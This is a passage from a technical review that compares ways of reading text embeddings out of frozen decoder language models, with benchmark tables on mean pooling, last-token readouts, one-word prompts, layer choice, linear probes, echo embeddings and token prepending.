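| FiQA2018 | 8.02 | 0.98 | 6.27 | 0.52 | 3.26 | 0.20 |
| NFCorpus | 9.03 | 2.64 | 12.97 | 5.63 | 3.90 | 1.74 |
| SCIDOCS | 2.80 | 0.27 | 3.80 | 0.70 | 4.25 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | 8.80 | 0.21 | 13.36 | 0.11 | 3.04 | 0.02 |
| TREC-COVID | 26.02 | 1.96 | 10.69 | 3.59 | 11.16 | 0.92 |
| Average | 20.3 | 2.4 | 19.8 | 5.7 | 12.4 | 1.7 |

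Mean pooling scores higher than the last token in all 21 comparisons, and some of the last-token scores are close to chance. The SciFact task is to find, among about 5,000 scientific abstracts, the one that supports or refutes a claim. With one relevant abstract per claim, a random ordering would score about 0.09 on average. Mistral-7B's last-token readout scores 0.35 and Qwen2-1.5B's scores 0.01.

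The mean's scores are mostly poor too. With mean pooling, the frozen model scores 8.02 on FiQA2018 and 42.10 on SciFact, which is too low for a practical search engine. In the same paper, NV-Embed-v2, an embedding model trained from Mistral-7B, scores 62.63 and 80.92 on these tasks.

The set-up may have handicapped both readouts. Ding and colleagues put an instruction such as "Given a financial question, retrieve user replies that best answer the question" before the text. If the average includes the instruction's tokens, this shared beginning makes the means of different texts more alike. The sample input in the paper's appendix ends with an EOS token. If the last-token readout used that position, its scores are weaker evidence about the text's own last token.

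Retrieval is also a hard test for a final state because queries and documents are different kinds of text. A short claim and a long abstract on the same subject may have quite different likely continuations. ArguAna pairs arguments with counterarguments, which are more alike in form, and Mistral-7B and Qwen2-1.5B get their best last-token scores on it. Gemma2-9B does better on SciFact, though, so differences in form can't be the whole explanation.

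### Longer inputs

Ding and colleagues tested the effect of length by adapting a sentence similarity task. People rate how similar two sentences are, and a readout scores well if its cosine similarities rank the pairs in the same order as the ratings. The researchers made longer inputs by joining sentences whose pairs had similar ratings. As the inputs grew, the last-token score fell sharply, while the mean-pooled score stayed stable and higher. A one-word prompt slowed the fall, but the last-token score still remained below the mean-pooled score.

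Recency bias alone is unlikely to explain that fall. Suppose two long texts each contain five sentences, and all five pairs are rated near 4. A readout that captured only the last sentence would still compare a pair rated near 4, so its score should not fall. Apparently the final state either represents even the recent text less well or mixes it with earlier text in a way that cosine similarity handles badly. The test's design probably also helps the mean, which can average out errors on individual pairs because all five have nearly the same rating. Part of the growing gap may therefore come from how the test combines sentences.

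Real documents are a better test of length, but Ding and colleagues report last-token results on long documents only with a one-word prompt. They do report mean-pooled results without a special prompt. The next table compares those results when the model can read 512 tokens of each document and when it can read 8,192.

| Dataset | Average words per document | Mistral-7B, 512 | Mistral-7B, 8,192 | Gemma2-9B, 512 | Gemma2-9B, 8,192 |
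|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMSum | 10,058 | 11.98 | 24.18 | 19.19 | 29.85 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 6,132 | 15.29 | 24.02 | 23.12 | 34.62 |
| SummScreenFD | 5,582 | 36.81 | 53.88 | 48.54 | 66.69 |
| NarrativeQA | 50,474 | 2.50 | 3.42 | 6.45 | 7.02 |

Every score rises when the average covers sixteen times as many tokens, so the extra text evidently adds more useful content than the averaging dilutes. NarrativeQA gains the least, perhaps because even 8,192 tokens cover only about an eighth of a typical document in that dataset.

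Dilution by irrelevant tokens still weakens mean pooling. Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting What Matters*, average only the tokens that seem informative. They divide a document into chunks, add a short summary prompt after each, and keep the tokens to which the prompt's final token attends strongly. A modified mask stops the document's tokens from attending to the prompts, so the prompts help choose the tokens without changing their states. On five long-document datasets at 8,192 tokens, selection raised Mistral-7B's average score from 32.44 to 39.15 and LLaMA-3.1-8B's from 31.30 to 40.59. At 512 tokens the gains were smaller (2.7 and 5.0 points), as one would expect if longer texts contain more irrelevant tokens. They chose the selection threshold by searching over five values, so some of the gain may come from tuning.

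### An EOS token or the text's own last token

Retrieval is only one use of embeddings. BehnamGhader and colleagues compared three readouts on 15 MTEB tasks, only three of which are retrieval tasks. The main subject of their paper is a way to convert decoders to bidirectional attention, but these are the scores of the unconverted models, with the causal mask in place and no further training:

| Model | EOS token | Mean pooling | Position-weighted mean |
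|---|---|---|---|
| S-LLaMA-1.3B | 27.72 | 33.03 | 34.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 33.23 | 45.83 | 47.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.12 | 43.00 | 44.01 |

Mean pooling scores 5 to 21 points higher than the EOS token, and weighting the mean by position adds another one or two. The gain from weighting is consistent with the causal mask, which lets later tokens attend to more of the text. But access to the text can't be the only factor, because the EOS token has the most and still scores lower.

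Mistral-7B has the lowest EOS score of the three models, more than five points below a model with less than a fifth as many parameters. With either average, it scores nine or ten points higher than that smaller model. Its EOS score is therefore a poor measure of how well the model represents text in general.

Tang and Yang left mean pooling out of their own experiments on trained embedding models, citing BehnamGhader and colleagues, among others, for its poor performance with causal attention. In the table, mean pooling with causal attention does perform poorly compared with bidirectional models, but it beats the EOS token in every frozen causal model.

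Comparing mean pooling only with the EOS token cannot show whether a poor EOS result comes from the final position or from the token itself. Roth, Rappensperger and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations in *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings via Prompt Engineering*. They used last-layer states to cluster the texts of 21 English MTEB datasets and measured how well the clusters matched the known categories. In larger models, they also compared the mean with the text's own last token.

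| Model | Appended EOS token | Text's own last token | Mean pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23.4 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | – | 33.4 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 22.8 | 28.9 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | – | 28.3 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 26.7 | 35.3 |

In Llama-3.2-1B, the EOS token scores 22.4 points below mean pooling, and using the text's own last token instead narrows the gap by 9.8 points. In Qwen3-0.6B, it narrows a 17.0-point gap by 6.1 points. The choice of token therefore explains a good part of the gap, but the last token still scores 9 to 13 points below mean pooling in all five models, and the gap persists in larger models. These are single runs without error estimates, though differences this large across 21 datasets are unlikely to be noise.

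The EOS token's weakness may come from its role in pretraining. After a sentence about interest rates, the next words are likely to concern finance, so the last word's state has to contain something about the topic. But training data usually consist of many documents in a row separated by EOS tokens, so the text after an EOS token is the start of an unrelated document. The preceding text is almost useless for predicting it, so training does little to make the model collect that text's content at the EOS token.

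The EOS token's constant input vector also makes its states more alike, but this should matter less for clustering. MTEB clusters texts with k-means, which groups vectors by Euclidean distance, and adding the same vector to all of them does not change those distances. The differences between EOS states are therefore probably less informative as well as smaller.

The type of text may also favor the text's own last token over EOS. Many of MTEB's clustering datasets consist of titles of papers, Reddit posts or forum questions, which often end in a content word. The last word of "Effects of aspirin on blood clotting" helps identify the paper's field, whereas an EOS token after the title receives that information only through attention. The last token's lead might be smaller in a dataset where every text ends in a full stop.

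### The choice of layer

All of Roth and colleagues' results use the last layer. The model normalises the final state from this layer and multiplies it by an output matrix to score every possible next token. *ReverseEOL* (2026) describes the last-token state of a frozen model as biased towards next-token prediction rather than the meaning of the input. A state from an earlier layer may contain more about the text, because the model has done less to turn it into a prediction.

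Tang and Yang appended an EOS token and scored its state at each layer of two frozen models on MTEB tasks. In both models, an earlier layer scored higher than the last. In Mistral-7B, the best layer beat the last by 8 points on sentence similarity and 4 on retrieval, on a 100-point scale. In Llama3-8B, the middle layers did better than the last.

A gain of 4 points is small compared with the mean's lead of about 18 points over the last token in Mistral-7B's retrieval average. The comparison is rough because the two results come from different datasets and different versions of the model, but a better layer alone probably isn't enough for the last token to match the mean in retrieval. Tang and Yang's curves also cover only the EOS token, and the mean might gain from an earlier layer too. A fair comparison would use each readout's best layer, chosen on separate data.

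There is some evidence that the choice of layer affects how well mean pooling works. Cheng and colleagues averaged the states of Mistral-7B's third-to-last layer on the same four long-document datasets that Ding and colleagues used. Their plain mean scored higher than Ding and colleagues' on all four, by an average of 1.9 points at 512 tokens and 2.6 at 8,192. Ding and colleagues list that layer only for their methods that add summary tokens, so their plain mean may come from the last layer. If so, the layer could explain the difference in scores, but so could other details of the two set-ups.

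The most useful layer for retrieval seems to be near the end. Using separate retrieval datasets, Ding and colleagues chose the third-to-last layer for Mistral-7B and the second-to-last for Gemma2-9B and the Qwen model, all with added summary tokens. Cheng and colleagues searched only the last seven layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B. A middle layer could still work better for another task, but a mean taken at intermediate layers would include the massive activations that occur there.

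Tang and Yang also found that the EOS states of neighbouring layers were strongly correlated, but those of distant layers were not. They suggest that distant layers may encode distinct aspects of a text. Low correlation is weak evidence for that, because two layers could hold exactly the same information in different coordinates and still have uncorrelated states.

### Cosine similarity and trained probes

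A low cosine score could likewise mean either that the information is missing or that it is present in a form cosine similarity cannot detect.

Suppose a text's vector has three components. The first is 10 for every text, the second is 3 or −3 depending on style, and the third is 1 or −1 depending on meaning. A query with the vector (10, 3, 1) compares with two documents as follows.

| Document | Vector | Cosine similarity to the query |
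|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, different style | (10, −3, 1) | 0.84 |
| Opposite meaning, same style | (10, 3, −1) | 0.98 |

Cosine similarity ranks the wrong document first because style contributes nine times as much to the dot product as meaning does. A linear probe with weights (0, 0, 1) uses only the third component and separates the two meanings perfectly.

After subtracting the constant component, the similarities are −0.8 and 0.8, and the wrong document still comes first. Dividing the style component by 3, so that style and meaning vary equally, produces a tie, with both similarities at 0. The vectors alone don't determine which component to prefer, but a probe can learn this from labelled examples.

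More generally, let $M$ be any invertible matrix, which may stretch, shrink or mix the components of a hidden state $h$. For every probe $w$ on the original states, another probe gives exactly the same scores on the transformed ones:

$$w \cdot h = (M^{-\top} w) \cdot (M h)$$

The best possible linear probe therefore performs equally well before and after the transformation. Cosine similarities generally change unless $M$ only rotates or reflects the vectors and scales them all equally. With limited data, a trained probe depends somewhat on scale, because training methods usually penalise large weights and a component with small values needs a large weight.

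MTEB's retrieval tasks rank documents by similarity, while its classification tasks train a logistic regression, a linear probe, on the embeddings. With the position-weighted mean, BehnamGhader and colleagues' frozen Mistral-7B scored 10.43 on retrieval and 71.14 on classification. After they converted the model and trained it for embeddings, retrieval rose to 38.05 and classification to 74.07. Across their four models, retrieval gained 16 to 28 points and classification 3 to 8. The two scores are on different scales, and some classification tasks are easy, so the gains aren't strictly comparable. But they suggest that much of what a classifier needs was already in the frozen states, in a form that cosine similarity didn't capture well.

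Individual states are also easy to read with a trained classifier. Linear classifiers trained on Mistral-7B's frozen last-layer states scored 90.86 on identifying parts of speech, 87.53 on dividing sentences into phrases and 96.52 on finding names, all higher than the scores for DeBERTa-v3-large, a strong bidirectional encoder. The classifiers labeled single words, so these results don't show that the final state contains a summary of the whole text.

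The ranking of readouts can also change with the task. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) used concept vectors and linear probes to detect environmental, social and governance content in text. The last token did best on the environmental task, and taking the maximum of each component over all tokens did best on the other two, so mean pooling was not the best on any task. The paper suggests that the environmental task was easy enough that the last token alone was sufficient.

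Unlike a cosine score, a linear probe has to be tested on texts outside its training set to show that the hidden states contain a property. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a probe can perfectly separate almost any 4,097 training texts, even if their labels are random.

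## Can a prompt put a sentence's meaning into the final token?

A well-chosen prompt can put a single sentence's meaning into the final token. A frozen model's final state mainly serves to predict how the text continues, which explains much of its poor performance without a prompt. A prompt can't undo the model's training, but it can make a one-word summary of the sentence the natural continuation. The state that predicts that word has to contain whatever the summary depends on.

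### The one-word prompt

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models*, introduced the standard prompt of this kind, PromptEOL (EOL stands for "explicit one-word limitation"). It puts the sentence into a fixed template:

> This sentence: "[text]" means in one word: "

The model processes this string once and doesn't generate anything. The embedding is the last layer's hidden state at the final token, the opening quotation mark. The words "in one word" discourage a long explanation, and the colon and quotation mark keep the model from predicting punctuation next.

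The predicted word and the vector are closely linked. If $h$ is the normalised final state and $u_w$ is the output matrix's vector for token $w$, the score of $w$ is the dot product $u_w \cdot h$, and for any two tokens $a$ and $b$,

$$\log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = (u_a - u_b)\cdot h$$

For the sentence "A jockey riding a horse", Jiang and colleagues found that "Equestrian" had the highest dot product with the final state. A sentence about a woman jumping fences on horseback should also give "Equestrian" a high score, so its state should point in a similar direction even though the two sentences share few words. Without "in one word" in the template, the highest-scoring word was one like "The", because the model was starting a longer explanation. Almost any explanation can start with "The", so the final state needs little information about the sentence to predict that word.

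The embedding still holds more information than one word. Mistral-7B has 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary and 4,096 numbers in its final state, so the full list of token scores generally determines the normalised state completely. Two sentences with the same top word can therefore have different vectors.

*Simple Techniques for Enhancing Sentence Embeddings in Generative Language Models* (Zhang, Chang and Li, 2024) compares three endings for the template. Each score is the average rank correlation with human ratings over seven sentence similarity datasets, multiplied by 100. All scores use the last layer.

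| Ending | OPT-6.7B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| means in one word: " | 72.10 | 68.76 | 70.03 | 73.32 |
| can be summarized as | 68.40 | 53.78 | 46.61 | 61.91 |
| means something | 56.82 | 52.48 | 55.08 | 58.94 |

The ending "means something" probably does badly because "something" already fills the place where a summary would go. The endings also differ in punctuation, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of "in one word".

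Jiang and colleagues got the idea from BERT, which fills in a masked word. Removing the full stop from the template "This sentence: [text] means [MASK]." lowered BERT's score on one dataset from 73.44 to 33.89. They suspected that the full stop led BERT to fit the meaning into one word. Zhang, Chang and Li found that an exclamation mark worked better than a full stop, and that three masked words before a full stop scored slightly higher than one (74.50 against 73.61). These results make the one-word explanation doubtful for BERT, even though the prompt it inspired works in decoders.

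### Variants of the prompt

Zhang, Chang and Li proposed two prefixes for the template. Pretended Chain of Thought adds "After thinking step by step,". The model doesn't write out any reasoning, so the phrase can only affect how it processes the tokens that follow. Knowledge Enhancement adds short advice on summarising, that a sentence's main subjects and actions usually matter more than its descriptive terms.

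Jiang and colleagues also tried putting a solved example first. When the example was "A jockey riding a horse." with the answer "Equestrian", OPT-2.7B's average rose from 69.30 to 78.18. They chose the best of 300 examples for each model using the development set of one of the seven datasets, so some of the gain comes from tuning to this kind of task.

*Meta-Task Prompting Elicits Embeddings from Large Language Models* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces MetaEOL, which uses eight prompts and averages the eight final states. GPT-4 wrote two prompts for each of four tasks: text classification, sentiment analysis, paraphrase identification and information extraction. One prompt describes rating a product review, then asks for the sentiment in one word.

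Lei and colleagues showed how the prompts change Mistral-7B's next-token predictions for a film review, "Smart and alert, thirteen conversations about one thing is a small gem." The table lists some of the ten most likely tokens under each prompt.

| Prompt | Likely next tokens |
|---|---|
| PromptEOL | I, one, a, thing, the, This, It, smart |
| Text classification | Culture, Pol, Bus, educ, Health |
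| Sentiment analysis | positive, good, very, negative, extremely |
| Paraphrase identification | smart, intelligent, short, clever, conversation |
| Information extraction | gem, smart, alert, small, conversation, thirteen |

The result for PromptEOL is much less clear than "Equestrian". Most of the likely tokens are function words, and few indicate that the reviewer liked the film. The classification prompt moves the state towards topics, but "Pol", "Bus" and "educ" begin the names of categories listed in the prompt, so they partly reflect the prompt rather than the review.

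MetaEOL's benefit comes from prompting for different tasks, not just from using more prompts. When Lei and colleagues averaged the PromptEOL prompt with seven paraphrases of it, LLaMA-2-7B's score fell from 70.03 to 62.72. The prompts for MetaEOL's four tasks scored between 67.06 and 73.03 separately and 75.96 together. Sentiment prompts scored lowest, probably because human similarity ratings depend on more than whether two sentences are equally positive.

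### Scores by layer and model

A comparison of these methods has to use the same layer for each. *ReverseEOL*, a paper from June 2026, tested them at layer 27 of 32 in LLaMA-2-7B, while Lei and colleagues used the last layer for their main results. The scores are again averages over the seven similarity datasets.

| Method, LLaMA-2-7B | Last layer | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|
| PromptEOL | 70.03 | 74.88 |
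| Pretended Chain of Thought | – | 77.23 |
| Knowledge Enhancement | – | 77.14 |
| MetaEOL | 75.96 | 77.95 |

Changing the layer raises PromptEOL's score by almost five points, more than any variant adds at layer 27. MetaEOL's lead over PromptEOL falls from 5.9 points at the last layer to 3.1. A paper that compares its own method at a well-chosen layer with PromptEOL at the last layer would therefore exaggerate the method's advantage.

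The ranking of the variants also changes between models. At the second-to-last layer of Gemma-2-2B, Knowledge Enhancement scores 73.94 and PromptEOL scores 69.69. In Qwen2.5-7B, PromptEOL scores higher than Knowledge Enhancement, 75.35 to 72.51, and also beats Pretended Chain of Thought. Larger models don't always score higher. Jiang and colleagues' OPT models reached 73.18 with 1.3 billion parameters and 68.84 with 66 billion.

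### Adding the reversed text

Even with a good prompt, the final token draws on earlier states that the model computed without access to later words. *ReverseEOL* tries to compensate by embedding each text twice, once in its original order and once with its words reversed, and averaging the two final states. The template for the second version describes the sentence as reversed. For example, "The little dog is chasing a cat" becomes "cat a chasing is dog little The", which lets "dog" attend to "cat" and "chasing", the words that come after it in the original.

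Adding the reversed text raised the similarity average by 2.6 to 3.9 points for the four prompts tested on LLaMA-2-7B at layer 27. Knowledge Enhancement with reversal scored highest, at 79.85. Across 32 MTEB datasets, reversal raised PromptEOL's average from 44.57 to 49.91. Reversal roughly doubled encoding time, whereas MetaEOL took about eight times as long as a single prompt.

The paper attributes the gain to the extra context that reversal gives each word, but its control experiments suggest this is only part of the explanation. The next table compares PromptEOL alone with averages that include a randomly shuffled or reversed copy of the text.

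| Input, LLaMA-2-7B | Sentence similarity | MTEB |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 74.88 | 44.57 |
| Original and shuffled | 76.74 | 48.21 |
| Original and reversed | 78.69 | 49.91 |

Shuffling produces about half of the gain on similarity and two thirds of it on MTEB. A shuffled copy also gives words new neighbours, but in an order that makes little sense. Some of the benefit may come from averaging two different vectors, which reduces errors they don't share. Reversal still clearly outperforms shuffling, so order matters too.

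The paper also cites a 7.2-point gain on retrieval as evidence that the method helps with long texts. However, PromptEOL gained 7.3 points on pair classification, where the texts are mostly tweets and short questions. Large gains therefore don't seem to require long texts, and the paper didn't vary length directly.

### Why the prompt reverses the ranking

Without a special prompt, mean pooling beat the last token on similarity and clustering. When *ReverseEOL* compared the readouts with the prompts, again at layer 27 of LLaMA-2-7B, the last token had the highest average every time.

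| Benchmark and prompt | Last-token | Mean pooling | Position-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, PromptEOL | 74.88 | 51.51 | 57.82 |
| Similarity, PromptEOL with reversal | 78.69 | 62.68 | 63.92 |
| Similarity, Pretended Chain of Thought | 77.23 | 50.59 | 56.76 |
| Similarity, Pretended Chain of Thought with reversal | 79.79 | 62.60 | 63.86 |
| MTEB, PromptEOL | 44.57 | 40.82 | 42.30 |
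| MTEB, PromptEOL with reversal | 49.91 | 43.64 | 44.81 |
| MTEB, Pretended Chain of Thought | 46.56 | 40.81 | 42.38 |
| MTEB, Pretended Chain of Thought with reversal | 50.95 | 43.81 | 45.01 |

In the same paper, the unprompted model's similarity score was 31.88 with the last token and 47.06 with the mean. Lei and colleagues report the same mean score for the last layer, so these two scores may not come from layer 27. But the choice of layer can't explain the reversal, because PromptEOL also scored 70.03 at the last layer.

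The causal mask explains why the prompt helps the last-token readout so much more than mean pooling. The words "means in one word" come after the sentence, so unlike the template's opening words, they cannot change the hidden state of any token in it. The request for a summary affects the states at the end of the template, and the last-token readout takes the final one, which the model uses to predict the summary.

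Mean pooling averages the final token's state with many others that the request did not affect. If the average includes all the tokens of a 20-token input, the final state has a weight of 1/20 in the plain mean and 20/210, almost twice as much, in the position-weighted mean. This fits the results, where the position-weighted mean beats the plain mean in every row but always scores below the last token.

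The last token leads overall on MTEB because of its scores on classification, reranking and retrieval. On pair classification, mean pooling beats it in all four comparisons, for example by 66.19 to 62.36 with plain PromptEOL. The position-weighted mean is also slightly ahead on clustering with PromptEOL (32.59 to 31.94).

Roth and colleagues found that the reversal also depends on the prompt and the model. They clustered texts using last-layer states from three prompts: PromptEOL's wording, a template stating that the sentence "belongs to the following cluster", and a question asking which cluster it belongs to.

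| Model and prompt | Mean pooling | Last-token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, no prompt | 45.8 | 33.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, one word | 46.1 | 43.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, following cluster | 45.3 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, question | 43.4 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, no prompt | 39.8 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, one word | 38.3 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, following cluster | 38.6 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, no prompt | 40.8 | 28.3 |
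| Qwen3-4B, following cluster | 40.3 | 46.3 |

The prompts hardly affect the mean, as expected with a causal mask, but they raise the last-token score by up to 13.6 points in Llama-3.2-1B and by 18 in Qwen3-4B. The last token beats the mean only with the "following cluster" prompt, and not in the smallest model. In Llama-3.2-1B it beats the unprompted mean by just one point. A prompted last token is therefore a much stronger choice for sentence similarity than for clustering.

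### Wording, length and missing attributes

The last words of a prompt matter most. *ReverseEOL* tried two other one-word prompts on Mistral-7B at the second-to-last layer. Asking the model to summarise the sentence in one word scored 75.43 on similarity, while asking for the sentence's "representative word" scored 59.60. By contrast, Lei and colleagues replaced a tenth of the words in their sentiment prompt with synonyms but left the final request for one word intact. Some of the synonyms were wrong in context ("online chopine" for "online platform"), yet the score had a standard deviation of only 0.67.

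Roth and colleagues suggest that questions work less well than commands because they produce less consistent states. It may also be because the answer doesn't come immediately after the question mark. If the model predicts a line break there, that state is less likely to encode the answer. In PromptEOL, only the answer can follow the opening quotation mark.

A text about several subjects is harder to summarise in one word than a sentence about one. The prompt doesn't strictly limit what the final state holds, since that state can give high scores to several words at once, but it favours whatever would determine the best single word. The evidence on length is mixed. When Ding and colleagues joined sentences into longer inputs, the one-word prompt slowed the last token's decline but left it below the mean. On the retrieval tasks in *ReverseEOL*, with texts of up to 512 tokens, PromptEOL scored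 26.92 with the last token and 20.96 with the mean. One likely reason for the difference is that real documents usually keep to one subject, while the joined sentences did not.

A vector can encode an attribute that the prompt doesn't mention and the predicted words don't show. PromptEOL's likely words for the film review barely reflected its sentiment. Yet when Lei and colleagues trained logistic regression classifiers on PromptEOL vectors from LLaMA-2-7B, the classifiers identified the sentiment of movie reviews with 90.63% accuracy on one dataset and 95.00% on another. Prompts written for sentiment raised these figures to 91.82% and 96.54%. Across seven classification tasks, task-specific prompts raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.5 points on six and didn't raise it on the seventh. The prompt therefore matters less for a trained classifier than for cosine similarity, which can't isolate sentiment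 from the rest of the vector.

### Asking a question before probing

Researchers who train probes can use the same method by placing a question after the text. A probe at the end of "Silver is used in catalytic converters" reads a state that helps predict how the sentence continues. If "Is the above statement correct?" follows, the final state helps predict an answer. The probe may then pick up the model's judgement of the statement as well as information the model would have represented without the question.

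Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, tested the effect on true and false statements about six topics, such as cities, animals and inventions. They trained a probe on each topic and tested it on the other five. They used two kinds of probe, both applied to LLaMA2-7B-Chat's final-token state. One was a small neural network. The other classified a statement by the dot product of its state with $\theta$, the difference between the average true state and the average false state.

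| Probe and layer | Accuracy without question | Accuracy with question |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, last layer | 55.7% | 75.2% |
| Neural network, last layer | 65.6% | 77.4% |
| Difference of averages, layer 16 | 51.7% | 79.2% |
| Neural network, layer 16 | 57.7% | 79.4% |

Adding "Is the above statement correct?" after the statement also made the $\theta$ vectors of different topics more alike. The cosine similarity between pairs of topics ranged from 0.25 to 0.70 without the question and from 0.73 to 0.85 with it. A probe trained on statements about cities is then more likely to work on statements about animals.

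The neural network is the fairer comparison at the last layer because the other probe, as the paper describes it, has no fitted constant. That probe could perform badly without the question simply because its threshold was in the wrong place. The team chose the question using labels from all six topics, including those used for testing, but this is a smaller concern because all ten questions they tried raised that probe's accuracy by at least 13 points.

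The benefit depended on the kind of statement. When the neural network was trained on plain affirmative statements, the question raised its accuracy on negated ones from 48.6% to 73.5%. On statements joined by "or", the question raised accuracy only from 50.3% to 53.3%, barely better than guessing.

To test whether probing adds anything to the model's own answer, Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. Choosing the more likely token gave an accuracy of 61.7%, well below either probe. They conclude that the hidden states contain information about truth that doesn't appear in the answers.

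That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is uneven. By the formula for next-token probabilities,

$$\log\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{No})} = (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}})\cdot h$$

At the last layer, the model's answer is therefore a linear probe with a fixed direction and a threshold of zero. The trained probes could learn their direction and, except for the one without a constant term, their threshold from labelled statements. If the model tends to favour "Yes", its answer could separate true from false statements quite well and still have low accuracy at a threshold of zero. Comparing AUROC instead of accuracy would remove this problem.

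A more direct test would use only statements that the model judges wrongly when asked. If the probe mostly agrees with the model's answers on these statements, it is largely measuring the answer. If it mostly agrees with the truth, the state contains information that the answer does not. The paper does not report this breakdown. It shows that a closing question makes a probe more accurate on new topics, but not how much of the improvement comes from the answer.

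Because of the causal mask, a question placed after the statement can't change the states at the statement's own tokens. A researcher can therefore measure what the question adds by comparing the state before it with the state after it, both taken from a single pass through the model. In their main experiments, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used a question that begins before the statement, "Does the statement … accurately reflect the truth?" Such a question doesn't allow this comparison, because its opening words can already change how the model processes the statement.

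## Can earlier tokens be given access to later ones?

Earlier tokens can get access to later ones without a new model. A prompt placed after the text improves the final state, but the mean still consists mostly of states that the model computed before it reached the end. Researchers have tried to give those states information about later text by repeating the text, copying summaries to the front, adding a vector from a second model, and removing the causal mask. All four methods raise scores in some models, but part of the gain comes from training or other changes made at the same time.

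### Repeating the text

Springer and colleagues' method, echo embeddings, puts the text into the input twice and averages over the second copy only. An example prompt is "Rewrite the sentence: x, rewritten sentence: x", where x is the text. The causal mask stays in place, but each token in the second copy can attend to every word of the text because the whole first copy comes before it.

When the earlier example, "The verdict was guilty", is repeated, the second "The" is at position 5, not counting the words of the prompt, and can attend to "guilty" at position 4. If the text ends in "innocent" instead, all four states in the second copy can change, whereas in a single copy only the last one could.

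Here too, a token's access to later words doesn't guarantee that its state encodes them. To repeat the text, the model only has to find the next word in the first copy. At the second "The", it must predict "verdict", and the later word "guilty" doesn't help. The instruction to rewrite the text encourages the model to use the first copy, but doesn't force each token's state to encode the rest of the text.

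Springer and colleagues built a test from 35 groups of three sentences with the same opening. In one group, all three sentences begin with a cat often sitting by the window. The cat then dreams of chasing birds in the first sentence, imagines bird pursuits in the second, and is too lazy to dream of chasing anything in the third. The test averages the model's states over the shared opening only, then compares the first sentence's average with each of the other two. If each sentence appears once in the input and the model uses a causal mask, both cosine similarities are exactly 1, because the opening's states can't depend on later tokens. If information about the endings does reach the opening, the first sentence should be closer to the second than to the third. With 35 invented examples, the test can detect whether this happens but is too small to measure how useful it is.

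Ding and colleagues measured the benefit more directly by stopping the second copy in echo embeddings from attending to the first. The average score on four sentence similarity tasks fell from 68.00 to 54.25. A second copy without that access is close to an ordinary causal reading of the text, so the 13.75-point drop is a rough estimate of how much the access helps.

The paper's control, which scored 67.89, is harder to interpret. The paper describes it as blocking attention from the first copy to the second, but the causal mask already forbids that, so the block should change nothing. The small difference in score may be numerical noise, or the experiment may have blocked something else, such as the second copy's attention to first-copy words that it could already attend to in its own copy. In that case the control would be more informative than the paper's description suggests, because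 it would isolate the value of the later words.

Repeating the text requires much more computation. With a causal mask, $n$ tokens have $n(n+1)/2$ permitted pairs, which is 131,328 for 512 tokens and 524,800 for 1,024. Doubling the text therefore roughly quadruples the number of attention scores and doubles the rest of the work. Ding and colleagues measured four times the memory use and about three times the running time, but other teams report smaller increases. BehnamGhader and colleagues needed about 64 hours for a full MTEB run with Mistral-7B using echo embeddings, and 44 without repetition. Lin and colleagues found that repetition doubled the time for medical abstracts and their queries, from 51 to 104 milliseconds per pair. Differences in text length and in how the software computes attention probably explain most of the disagreement.

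### Copying a summary to the front

Token Prepending, proposed by Fu and colleagues, adds a placeholder before the text instead of a second copy. After each early layer, the method copies the state at the end of the text into the placeholder's position before the next layer runs. Every token can then attend to a summary of the whole text.

The mask's zeros are still there, but the proof that information never moves backwards no longer applies. The proof relies on states changing only through masked attention and operations on single positions, and the copying step is neither. In "The verdict was guilty", this step copies the state at "guilty" to the front after layer 1, so "The" can attend to it in layer 2.

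Ding and colleagues argue that one vector is too small to summarise a long document. Their Hierarchical Token Prepending gives each sentence its own summary. For a text with two sentences, $S_1$ and $S_2$, the input becomes

$$[G_1,\; G_2,\; P_1,\; S_1,\; P_2,\; S_2]$$

Between layers, the software copies the state of each sentence's last token, usually a full stop, into the local placeholder $P$ before that sentence. It then copies each $P$ into the matching global placeholder $G$ at the front, so a word in the first sentence can attend to a summary of the second through $G_2$. For Mistral-7B, Ding and colleagues report copying in layers 1 to 7 and a mean-pooled readout from the third-to-last layer.

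The next table gives average nDCG@10 over the seven retrieval datasets on which plain mean pooling beat the last token. Memory and time are multiples of what plain mean pooling uses, shown as ranges across the three models.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2-1.5B | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 20.3 | 19.8 | 12.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Echo, mean | 21.1 | 20.3 | 13.7 | 4.00 | 2.85–3.45 |
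| Token Prepending, mean | 19.8 | 24.5 | 11.3 | 1.01–1.06 | 1.03–1.16 |
| Token Prepending, one-word prompt and last token | 7.8 | 27.4 | 10.4 | 1.01–1.05 | 1.02–1.18 |
| Hierarchical, mean | 24.8 | 25.9 | 14.6 | 1.10–1.18 | 1.08–1.20 |

The hierarchical method has the best average in two of the three models and takes at most a fifth longer than the plain mean. In Gemma2-9B, Token Prepending with a one-word prompt scores higher, so the paper's claim that the hierarchical version consistently outperforms it is too strong. Echo embeddings gain only about a point in each model but take three times as long to run. With a mean readout, the simpler Token Prepending scores below the plain mean in two of the three models.

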